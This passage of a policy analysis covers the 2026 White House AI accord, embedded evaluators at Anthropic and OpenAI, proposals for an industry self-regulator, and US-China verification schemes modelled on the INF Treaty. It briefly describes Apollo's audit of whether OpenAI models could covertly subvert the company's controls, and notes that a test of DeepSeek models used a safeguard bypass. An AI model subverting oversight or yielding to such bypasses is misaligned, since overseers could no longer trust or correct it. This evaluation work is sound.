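The accord covers training as well as released products, so it would apply to an incident like the Hugging Face breach, which California's reporting duty did not cover. The outside audit is less impressive because an auditor who checks only whether controls operate as intended could pass a company with weak controls. Audits against a company's own framework have the same problem. The companies also commit to giving the auditor's report to the board committee, but not to the government or the public, so outsiders might learn that an audit took place but not what it found.

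Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies promise only to meet and set standards and best practices. One signatory could bring in a dozen specialists for a year and another could hire a consultancy for three weeks, and both could say they had kept the promise.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that lied about its audits might still face a consumer protection case. A case against a company that hired a lenient auditor and said so would be harder to bring, because the accord does not forbid this.

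The accord originally set no deadlines either. CNA reports that administration officials met the signatories on 3 December and announced some. By 31 December 2026, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies should have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, and they "will aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. These dates make it easier to notice a company that has done nothing, though the White House announced no penalty for missing them. It also isn't clear whether all six companies must meet the same minimum standards or each can write its own.

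### Companies that did not sign

Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, were represented at the White House event, but neither company signed the accord. The reasons are unclear, though it seems unlikely that Microsoft opposed outside evaluators, since Nadella had publicly supported embedding them. Both companies develop models and rent computing power to other developers, so their absence leaves a gap in the accord's coverage even among large American companies.

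No Chinese or European developer signed, and neither did the smaller American laboratories. According to the text, safety starts with "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" having good internal controls, but the accord commits only the companies whose leaders signed. It sets no threshold for computing power or revenue, so the size and capability of a company's models do not affect whether it is covered.

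The accord also cannot reach those outside it. Ports can refuse to admit a dangerous ship and nuclear suppliers can refuse to sell uranium, but the signatories did not agree to withhold anything from anyone. Nvidia, which signed, sells chips to most of the other signatories and to many companies that did not sign. It could in theory have asked its largest customers to accept an audit, but the accord does not require this, and a company that did it alone would probably lose sales.

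The text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until a legislature does so, a developer can avoid the accord by declining to sign it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do, had begun to receive employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, describes six METR employees with office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. Clubic adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues.

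Anthropic does not give METR customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of its models. It worries that the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for rivals, but it says it will generally try to share architectural details when a question requires them. METR must also keep the team's work from METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects. This protects a developer's secrets but makes it harder for an evaluator to apply at one company what it has learned at another.

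Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators. At the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's permission to publish. At the middle level, they see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions. METR is at the highest level, with employee-like access and similar publication rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest, though Anthropic may raise its level after the current review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, which is owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

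OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reproduces many of the terms. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) report some of the restrictions.

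| Agreement | What the evaluators examine | What they can see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors do | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Material for a narrow review | Anthropic must approve publication |
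| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions | Selected models, training data, code and monitoring systems | Four months; agreed claims and models; staff whom OpenAI selects |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Intermediate versions of the model, and training, test and monitoring records | One training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, safety documents and researchers | OpenAI must approve each in advance |
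| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

METR is evaluating two rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI, so its agreements with them can be compared fairly directly. It can look across much of Anthropic, while at OpenAI it will study one run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR will set its own priorities within that run, and OpenAI has provisionally agreed to another test of its monitoring systems. METR may learn as much about this run as it learns about any at Anthropic, but it will have less basis for a conclusion about OpenAI as a whole.

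Apollo's agreement is also narrow, but it gives its six researchers specific claims to confirm or reject. They will assess four: that training did not reward subversion of OpenAI's controls, that demanding tests do not elicit such subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. An evaluator with unrestricted access to the company but no agreed question might produce a vaguer report.

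METR's work at Anthropic probably falls between AAL-2 and AAL-3 on the scale Brundage and colleagues proposed. METR has continuing access to much of the company but can't normally see how its models are built. Apollo's access looks closer to AAL-2, and covers only the models and periods OpenAI has agreed to. Both developers can truthfully say they have embedded evaluators, but outsiders should not be equally confident about the two companies.

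Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced any agreement to embed evaluators by early December, though as signatories they were due to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had welcomed the accord as "a significant positive step".

An earlier exercise treated developers more equally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer gave METR its most capable internal model, including the raw text of the model's reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR examined the companies over the same period and plans to repeat the exercise at intervals, whether or not they release anything new. Each participant got a private report and approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. Participation was voluntary, but readers could compare developers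 that had provided the same kinds of evidence.

### Who controls the published findings

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. A source told Reuters that Anthropic later became more open. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

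Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Apollo's terms at OpenAI are fairly similar. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how they make those conclusions harder for readers to assess.

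Apollo also faces a restriction on publishing what it learns from OpenAI's staff. If an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can't publish this based on the conversation alone. It must either establish the fact independently, perhaps from system records, or ask OpenAI to confirm it in a formal statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

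The restriction has some justification, because an engineer may be mistaken or may not know that a second system was running. But it gives OpenAI considerable influence over any finding that left no written record. A reader who learns only that OpenAI declined to confirm something can't tell whether the matter was trivial or alarming.

METR's terms at Anthropic therefore differ from Apollo's at OpenAI mainly in access. Apollo has wide freedom to publish its conclusions, but it can base them only on what OpenAI has agreed to show it.

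### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's pledge

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but says the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment to employee-level access. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge of 12 September. The accord is much easier to satisfy because it requires only an independent auditor or evaluator.

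Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, relaying an NPR report, states that evaluators may have substantive discussions only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. They must involve OpenAI's management before talking to anyone else, and they have no access to Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, argues that employees help evaluators find what they would otherwise miss.

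Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI employee, was the technical contact for the outside investigators after the Hugging Face breach. He said that OpenAI was treating evaluators as contractors for particular tasks. Goodfire fits this description best, because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and includes helping to debug training runs. Mowshowitz also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but Goodfire's task looks more like product improvement than verification.

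OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluations and that the company expects its relationships with evaluators to deepen. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and says that evaluators receive the resources each assessment needs, including some source code and training data. Evaluators can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI agreed not to hide information from Apollo merely because the information is unfavourable, but it can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons.

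OpenAI has a reasonable case for starting with limited projects. Apollo may not need to read every employee's messages to tell whether training rewarded deception, and a leak would be damaging. But Altman promised to match Anthropic, which already gives its evaluators much broader access, and OpenAI has announced no date for doing the same. Even without an industry standard, OpenAI could use Anthropic's terms as a starting point. The critics seem right that the pledge remains unfulfilled, though Anthropic also falls short of the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions by keeping its model architecture closed and requiring SecureBio to get permission to publish.

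More access would not guarantee good findings, because evaluators also need time and suitable methods. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that the investigators of the Hugging Face breach had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a similar point in its title.

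Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report, says that before the November agreements, OpenAI fired three people for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them, Korbak and Mikita Balesni, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and the public evidence doesn't settle who is right, but Balesni said former colleagues had become afraid to speak. The AI Evaluator Forum's fourth condition would not address this fear, because it protects evaluators and not the employees who confide in them.

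### A self-regulator for AI developers

The voluntary agreements leave each company to negotiate its own terms. Demis Hassabis has proposed an industry standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Such a body could replace the separate agreements with one set of rules and employ specialists who would be hard to recruit on government salaries.

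FINRA is funded by its member firms, but it also regulates them. It writes rules for brokers, inspects their records, and can fine or expel a firm. The SEC approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. A similar body for AI might set common terms for evaluators' access, decide which evaluators qualify, and assign them to companies, as Anthropic's June proposal for federal law also suggested.

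Whether such a body could bind a developer that refused to join depends on the law behind it. Federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the American public to join FINRA. Congress authorised FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, in 1938 as a voluntary body. Brokers had a strong commercial reason to join, because members could deny outsiders the trade discounts they gave one another. Some stayed out anyway, and from the 1960s the SEC had to run a separate programme to supervise them. In 1983 Congress ended that programme and made membership compulsory.

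AI developers could try a similar commercial incentive, but they would face legal risks without help from Congress. The members of a new standards body could agree not to sell computing power to any developer that refused evaluators. This might be effective if Google, Microsoft and Amazon all joined, since few small developers own enough chips to manage without them. But it could also look like an illegal agreement to shut out competitors. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their direct telephone lines to a non-member dealer without giving him a reason or a hearing. Amodei warns that some forms of coordination between developers are legally difficult and will need government support.

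If Congress required membership, it would also have to provide for government supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC reviewed the decision. An AI standards body that could put a developer out of business would presumably need a similar safeguard. The law could extend the membership requirement to foreign companies that sell models to Americans, but like other market-access conditions, it would have little influence over a developer with no American business.

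FINRA would also be hard to copy because the AI industry has so few companies. FINRA supervises more than 3,000 firms and can expel one without much effect on its own budget. A body for frontier AI might have six large members, each paying a substantial share of its costs and employing many of the people qualified to write its rules. Smaller developers would widen the membership, but they might suspect the largest companies of setting standards that no one else could afford.

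## A United States and China agreement, and those outside it

The White House accord and the agreements on embedded evaluators cover only American companies. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments could cover developers in both countries. The two governments have no such agreement on AI. But in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of each other's missile bases, although neither trusted the other.

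### Matching inspections of unequal arsenals

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* explains that the United States wanted equal limits and rights for both countries and would not include British or French missiles. The limit for both was zero, which required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019). Each of the American missiles carried one warhead, but 654 of the Soviet missiles carried three. The Soviet leadership probably accepted the unequal cuts partly because American missiles in West Germany could hit Soviet territory within minutes, whereas the Soviet missiles could reach hardly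 any of the United States beyond Alaska.

Both sides had the same inspection rights. Each could make 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, or 185 in all. Inspectors flew to an agreed airport before naming the base they wanted to see, and the host then had nine hours to get them there. They could look inside only buildings, vehicles and containers big enough to hold a banned item. Some of the missiles were based in allied countries such as West Germany and Czechoslovakia, which were not parties to the treaty but agreed to admit the inspectors.

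Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors living beside one of the other's factories for up to 13 years. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes how they watched the gates day and night and patrolled the perimeter but could not go in. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors weighed and measured the rail cars that came out and scanned the missile inside its canister, because the SS-25's second stage was 20 centimetres longer than the SS-20's. They could have a canister opened eight times a year.

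The United States had no comparable factory. For reciprocity, it opened to Soviet inspectors a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for its banned Pershing II missile until 1987. The two sides therefore had the same number of inspectors and the same rights, but the Americans were watching a working missile factory, while the Soviets were watching a plant that no longer made the banned product. The Soviet Union probably exposed more secrets. Its factory also gave more cause for suspicion, so identical inspections would have made less sense if the aim had been equal assurance.

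China took no part in the treaty and went on building missiles in the banned ranges. In February 2019 the White House (2019) announced that the United States would leave, mainly because Russia had deployed a banned missile. The United States had accused Russia of cheating since 2014, which Russia denied. The White House also said that China and Iran, which were not bound by the treaty, each had more than 1,000 missiles of the prohibited kind. An American admiral had told senators in 2017 that the treaty was making it harder to keep up with China. Critics replied that American ships and aircraft could already hit the same targets without breaking the treaty.

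When the United States formally withdrew on 2 August, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo cited Russia's violation, the Arms Control Association reports. It isn't clear whether the United States would have left over China alone. But the growing arsenal of China, which was outside the treaty, had made the treaty less valuable to the United States, and Russia's violation then gave it a legal reason to leave. The right to inspect had also expired in 2001, so neither side could send inspectors to settle the dispute over the Russian missile.

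### Why the same access can cost one side more

Inspections like these are unusual, even though an arms race costs both sides money and inspectors could in principle make cheating visible. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals seldom agree to inspections because inspectors learn more than whether the other side is cheating. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Inspectors have to see enough to reassure the state that sent them, but not so much that this state would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement.

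They express the first requirement as an inequality. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, a state will keep its promise not to arm if

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret work succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side detects work that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the state can receive under the agreement for complying, and the state loses it once the other side learns of the cheating. G is what the state gains if the secret work succeeds, and k is what the work costs.

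Suppose that S is 40, G is 100 and k is 4. If secret work has a 20 percent chance of success, inspectors need at least a 25 percent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 40 percent, the required chance of detection rises to about 83 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why fast-moving technology is hard to control. If a few months of hidden training could produce a decisive lead in AI, inspectors would need to be nearly certain of finding it.

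The second requirement limits how much access a state can give. Suppose a treaty requires both states to open up enough to give inspectors a 50 percent chance of detecting cheating. If one can safely go as far as 80 percent and the other only 40, the second would have to refuse the treaty, even though it treats them identically. According to Coe and Vaynman, the limit depends on which other secrets are kept in the same place. A country whose army runs the factories and whose government hides its weaknesses from its own people has more to lose from an inspection than a country with a free press and privately owned factories, which has already revealed much of what an inspector might learn.

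A state may refuse inspectors for reasons unrelated to the agreement, and Iraq after the Gulf War is their clearest case. The office responsible for hiding Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes was also in charge of his personal safety, and the presidential palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspecting either would have shown how to overthrow him, which the United States was trying to do, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed these inspections even after it had suspended its programmes. American officials took this as evidence that it was still hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

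The INF talks show that a better procedure can limit what inspectors learn. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they couldn't accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and radar. Under the later version, inspectors used size limits and a sensor at the factory gate to check whether a missile was banned, and learned little else about it.

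The Soviet leadership also changed its mind, deciding that the army was resisting inspectors mainly to hide waste and incompetence. This is a slight problem for the theory, because the factories held the same secrets as before and only the leadership's opinion of them had changed. If the danger is whatever leaders believe it to be, the theory could explain almost any outcome afterwards. Relying on what officials wrote at the time reduces this problem. Vaynman's recent book gives politics a larger role and argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

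*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the argument to a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare any large training run in advance. To check the size of a run, monitors might need to know how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how busy they are. They would then also learn how quickly the inspected country could assemble computing power in an emergency, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites work for its armed forces or intelligence agencies.

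The two countries would probably be giving away different secrets. American companies would worry most about revealing their training methods, which are worth more to a rival that is behind. China might worry about showing how few advanced chips it has. Similarly, Britain resisted inspections of its army and air force between the world wars partly because they would reveal how weak its forces were. There is no obvious way to compare the value of these secrets, so an equal number of inspectors would not mean an equal burden.

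Daley also warns that better monitoring can make agreement harder. AI tools can draw conclusions that a human analyst would miss from routine records, such as how often chips fail. A government that fears this will release less data, which leaves its rival less certain and more inclined to ask for access. Part of the dispute will be political in any case. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical expert, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

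### Six ways to watch the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out how two rival states might check large AI projects, meaning those that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would confirm that each declared project was what the developer claimed, and that nobody was running an undeclared one in a known or hidden data centre. The paper describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle be sufficient on its own if fully developed.

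| Layer | What it checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | What a chip has been running, from records that the chip keeps | Buyers may not trust the supplier; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Whether the data passing between chips fit the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work adds up to all the computing that took place | Unsolved technical problems; inspectors need separate computers that both sides trust |
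| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Useless if the few people involved are loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Whether people's accounts agree | Useless if they lie well |
| National intelligence | Hidden data centres and any other violation | Hostile, and hard for third parties to confirm |

The sensor layer works rather like the record checks at a chemical plant. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and the meters show all of them were busy for 90 days, or 900,000 chip-days. The operator declares projects that should have taken 700,000 chip-days, and inspectors confirm this by re-running samples of the work on their own computers. The operator has to explain the remaining 200,000. If each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the unexplained work comes to roughly 7 × 10^24 FLOP, about twice what it took to train DeepSeek-V3.

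The three technical layers look more equal than a visit by foreign experts, because both countries could install identical meters and taps. These devices would also expose less, since they can be built to report only whether the work done matches the work declared. But American companies design most of the best chips, so China would have to trust an American product to monitor Chinese laboratories. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in a chip it sold there, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any back door. Baker and colleagues treat untrusted suppliers as one of the severe problems with this layer and suggest that both sides examine the designs.

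The layers that depend on people are less equal in the two countries. An engineer who reports a hidden project to an international body might lose their job and go to court in California, but might reasonably expect prison in China. If a hotline received no calls from either country, the lack of calls from the United States would therefore be more reassuring. The paper discusses ways to protect whistleblowers from their own governments, but a foreign inspectorate couldn't do much for someone under arrest.

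These human layers are also the only ones the two governments could start using soon. The paper concludes that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. It is a working paper based on published research and 18 interviews, and it has not been formally peer reviewed. One of its authors, Brundage, also campaigns for audits. Its long list of unsolved problems makes it more convincing as a research plan than as evidence that a treaty could be verified now.

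### A ban that two governments would run

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long argued that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, has drafted a much stricter agreement. It would stop the development of such systems, perhaps for decades. In the draft, Scher and colleagues divide training runs by size:

- above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a new model;
- from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs approval and must accept monitoring;
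- below 10^22 FLOP, a developer needs no permission.

The upper limit is a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier developers. DeepSeek-V3 would have exceeded it. The draft has no revenue or spending test, so all three hypothetical developers from earlier would have exceeded it too. Judged by the wording of its main rule, the draft is one of the most equal proposals in the field.

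Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, and built-in controls would later replace some of their visits. Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored site than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. To find undeclared chips, governments would use sales records, electricity data, informants and challenge inspections like those in the chemical weapons treaty. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods, since a more efficient method could produce a dangerous model under the limit. These restrictions would probably be the hardest part to verify, because inspectors would rely mainly on interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers.

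At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^24 in about five years. The 16-chip rule would therefore let a small private cluster train a model that needs approval without anyone noticing, but the cluster could not realistically break the main ban. A hundred such clusters working together could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 18 days if they lost no time in communicating. Training over the internet is much slower, but inspectors would still have to look for groups of small clusters as well as large buildings.

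The agreement would be less equal in how it was run. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing Executive Council, and other powerful states might join later. Scher and colleagues say a small council can change the rules quickly. A technical body would coordinate the checks, but the draft gives special support to the two leading countries' own verification efforts. A member such as Brazil would accept the same ban and the same inspectors as China but have less say over both. The agreement would still be fairer than the nuclear treaty in one respect, because inspectors would check the states in charge as thoroughly as everyone else.

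States that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. They might then face sanctions and visa bans, and the coalition would "disrupt" dangerous projects if it had to, which could presumably mean sabotage or an attack. States that joined would get security benefits and access to computing for permitted uses. Jurisdictional certification would also use trade to press outsiders into joining, but would leave them free to build whatever they liked if they accepted the consequences for trade. This draft would apply its ban to states whether or not they joined.

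The paper defends this by estimating how little a partial agreement would achieve. It estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next competitor would probably need a couple of years if both countries paused. These are rough guesses, and the paper accepts that no government is currently willing to sign anything like its draft agreement. It also lists the agreement's drawbacks, which include the loss of useful AI, the risk of leaks, and more power for authoritarian governments.

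### What can be checked without permission

Both proposals depend on governments agreeing to inspections. A government that is refused an inspection can still learn something by other means. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without sending inspectors to one another's shipyards, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it. The same governments failed to limit aircraft, partly because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers.

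Satellites can show a large data centre's buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and chipmakers' sales records give a fair idea of how many advanced chips have gone where. However, those records don't track smuggled chips, and foreign suppliers can't see the growing number of chips that China makes itself. Satellite images also can't show whether chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so Baker and colleagues count the images as a supplement and not as one of their six layers of verification.

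A foreign government can test a model thoroughly once the developer publishes its weights. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, did this in a July 2026 study of Chinese open-weight models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested DeepSeek's models the year before. It reported that the most secure of them complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass the safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. The Center is part of the Commerce Department, which has an interest in making American products look better, but anyone who doubts its results can download the same weights and repeat the test.

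A Chinese developer that has signed no agreement but publishes its model's weights may give outside testers deeper access than an American company gives the evaluators in its offices. The testers can retrain the model to see what it can do, and they don't need approval to publish their findings. China can't do the same with the best American models, whose developers keep the weights secret.

But testers can learn little from published weights about how a developer made the model. They can count its parameters, but they must rely on the developer's claim about how much text it was trained on. If DeepSeek had claimed to have trained V3 on 4 trillion tokens instead of 14.8 trillion, the formula used earlier would give about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the draft agreement's limit, and testers couldn't tell from the weights alone whether the claim was true. They also can't see accidents during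 training, the security of the laboratory, or a better model that the company has kept for itself. Embedded evaluators are supposed to examine these things, and an outsider can do so only with the developer's help.

### The dialogue that began in September

The two governments have so far agreed to talk. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned another exchange by November.

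An incident channel could be useful if, for example, one country's AI agents broke into computers in the other. But it doesn't give either government a right to inspect anything, so each would have to take the other's account largely on trust. Between this announcement and the White House accord four days later, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported. Washington seems willing to discuss dangers with Beijing, but not to limit American development in exchange for a limit on Chinese development.

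China has called for international rules on AI since at least 2023, when it published its Global AI Governance Initiative, and in 2025 it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. It wants developing countries to have a larger voice, and it objects to closed groups of states and to restrictions on technology. These proposals mostly concern access to AI and influence over its rules, and they don't commit China to opening its own laboratories to inspection.

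The last step of Amodei's September plan is coordination with authoritarian governments. He would attempt it "to the extent this is possible" and take the difficulty of verification seriously. He also says coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without giving up the American lead. Anthropic has argued separately that democracies must lead in AI and should not help the Chinese Communist Party catch up by giving it American computing power.

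The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, written before the September essay, criticised Amodei's earlier plans because they treated universal participation as a distant aspiration. It points out that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people in every country, whatever their government. Amodei could reply that democracies are more likely to get China to agree to terms if they are ahead in AI. But China has little reason to accept terms meant to keep it behind.

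The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had already recommended that the United States and China use talks for something more practical, writing joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and preparing ways to verify them. It cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. Daley similarly suggests that scientists from both sides start testing monitoring devices now, to find out what the devices detect and what they leak. Seismologists did comparable work on nuclear tests for two decades before governments agreed on a treaty. AI developers are unlikely to wait that long, but testing of the devices could begin before anyone has settled what to limit.

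### Whose lead an agreement would protect

China has good reason to suspect that a limit on training would preserve an American advantage. The draft agreement would stop new large models but allow continued use of existing ones. American companies have the most capable of these, so China would have weaker systems for as long as the ban lasted. Scher and colleagues, however, list the loss of the American lead among the disadvantages. Both views can be right, because the United States would keep its current models but lose the chance to build better ones. How much this matters depends on how long the ban lasts and how large the gap is when it starts.

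An agreement to declare training runs in advance would let both countries keep training, so it wouldn't freeze the gap between them, but the leader would have more reason to object. As Daley notes, a country that expects a breakthrough to give it a lasting advantage won't want to warn its rival, while the country behind may welcome the warning. The same monitoring duty could therefore benefit China much more than the United States, or the reverse if China took the lead. Agreement is probably easiest when neither country is sure of winning.

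American critics object that China could cheat undetected. They are right about small projects, training methods and research, which nobody can yet verify in either country. A training run that needs tens of thousands of chips is harder to hide, because it takes a large building and a great deal of electricity. China has also let in American inspectors before, though only under threat of a trading ban. They have examined the work of Chinese companies' auditors since 2022. Chinese officials could raise the same objection about the United States, whose intelligence agencies have classified data centres that no foreigner is likely to enter.

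Part of the disagreement is about how much doubt is acceptable. American negotiators knew that INF inspectors could not find every hidden missile, and they settled for a system that would probably catch cheating large enough to matter. Opponents of an AI agreement can always describe a way to evade it, and supporters will have to show that evasion on a dangerous scale would be slow, expensive or visible.

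Even a well-verified agreement between the United States and China would leave other countries outside it. The INF Treaty left out China, which spent decades building missiles that helped make the treaty unattractive to Washington. If the estimate in the draft agreement is right, a developer in a third country could catch up with a paused AI frontier in about two years. It might not need to build anything at home, because it could rent chips in several countries and keep each part of the work below the reporting limit. Even if the United States and China verified each other perfectly, they would still have to persuade the countries hosting those chips to allow checks.

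## What equal duties cost, and who pays

An agreement between the United States and China would send inspectors to companies that already answer to several authorities. A large American developer that sells in Europe must send model reports to the European Commission and incident reports to California. Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028, and companies that signed the White House accord have also promised an outside audit under it. Such a developer probably has the highest total regulatory costs in the industry. But a start-up with only one of these duties may struggle more to meet it, because the same audit takes a much larger share of its money and staff.

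Complaints about regulation often mix up the burdens on large developers and start-ups, which call for different remedies. A large developer saves work when regulators accept reports it has already filed elsewhere. That does little for a start-up with only one report to file, which needs a lighter duty or help paying to comply.

### What a developer gives up

The auditor's bill is only part of the expense. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, point out that senior managers must negotiate the terms, employees must sit for interviews, and lawyers must decide which documents to hand over. Fees rise with the time a review takes, so a company whose records are scattered across departments pays more. Some of these costs stay the same however narrow the review is, so even a narrow one may be too much for a small company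 with few managers. The paper suggests appointing one employee to deal with the reviewers, but at a firm of 50 people this might take an engineer away from building safeguards.

A delayed release can cost a large company more than the audit itself. Suppose Alder, the large developer in the earlier examples, expects a new model to add 5 percent to its $20 billion of yearly AI revenue. If outside tests hold up the release for four weeks, Alder loses about $77 million in sales. If the testers can work while Alder is still finishing the product, it may lose no sales. A regulator might therefore save Alder more money by letting the tests start early than by halving the auditor's fee.

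Checks also expose secrets, such as source code and training data, to more people. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Such incidents seem rare, at about a dozen a year among thousands of companies. But a developer can't get its weights back once someone has copied them. Companies can log every file a reviewer opens and keep the most sensitive documents in one room. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists a secure on-site environment among its protocols. Cedar has less to lose than Alder because it publishes its weights, though a reviewer could still learn how it trains its models.

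A review can also create legal trouble. If it shows that a company knew about a danger and did little, a court may treat the review as evidence of negligence. A developer that fears lawsuits may therefore prefer an auditor who writes less down.

Developers covered by several laws also have to report the same events more than once. If one of Alder's models caused a death, Alder would have to report it to New York, California and the European Commission. One investigation would supply most of the facts, but Alder's lawyers would have to check three sets of definitions. A developer that updates its models often will also need to repeat some checks. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make parts of an audit misleading within days or weeks.

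### What the published estimates are worth

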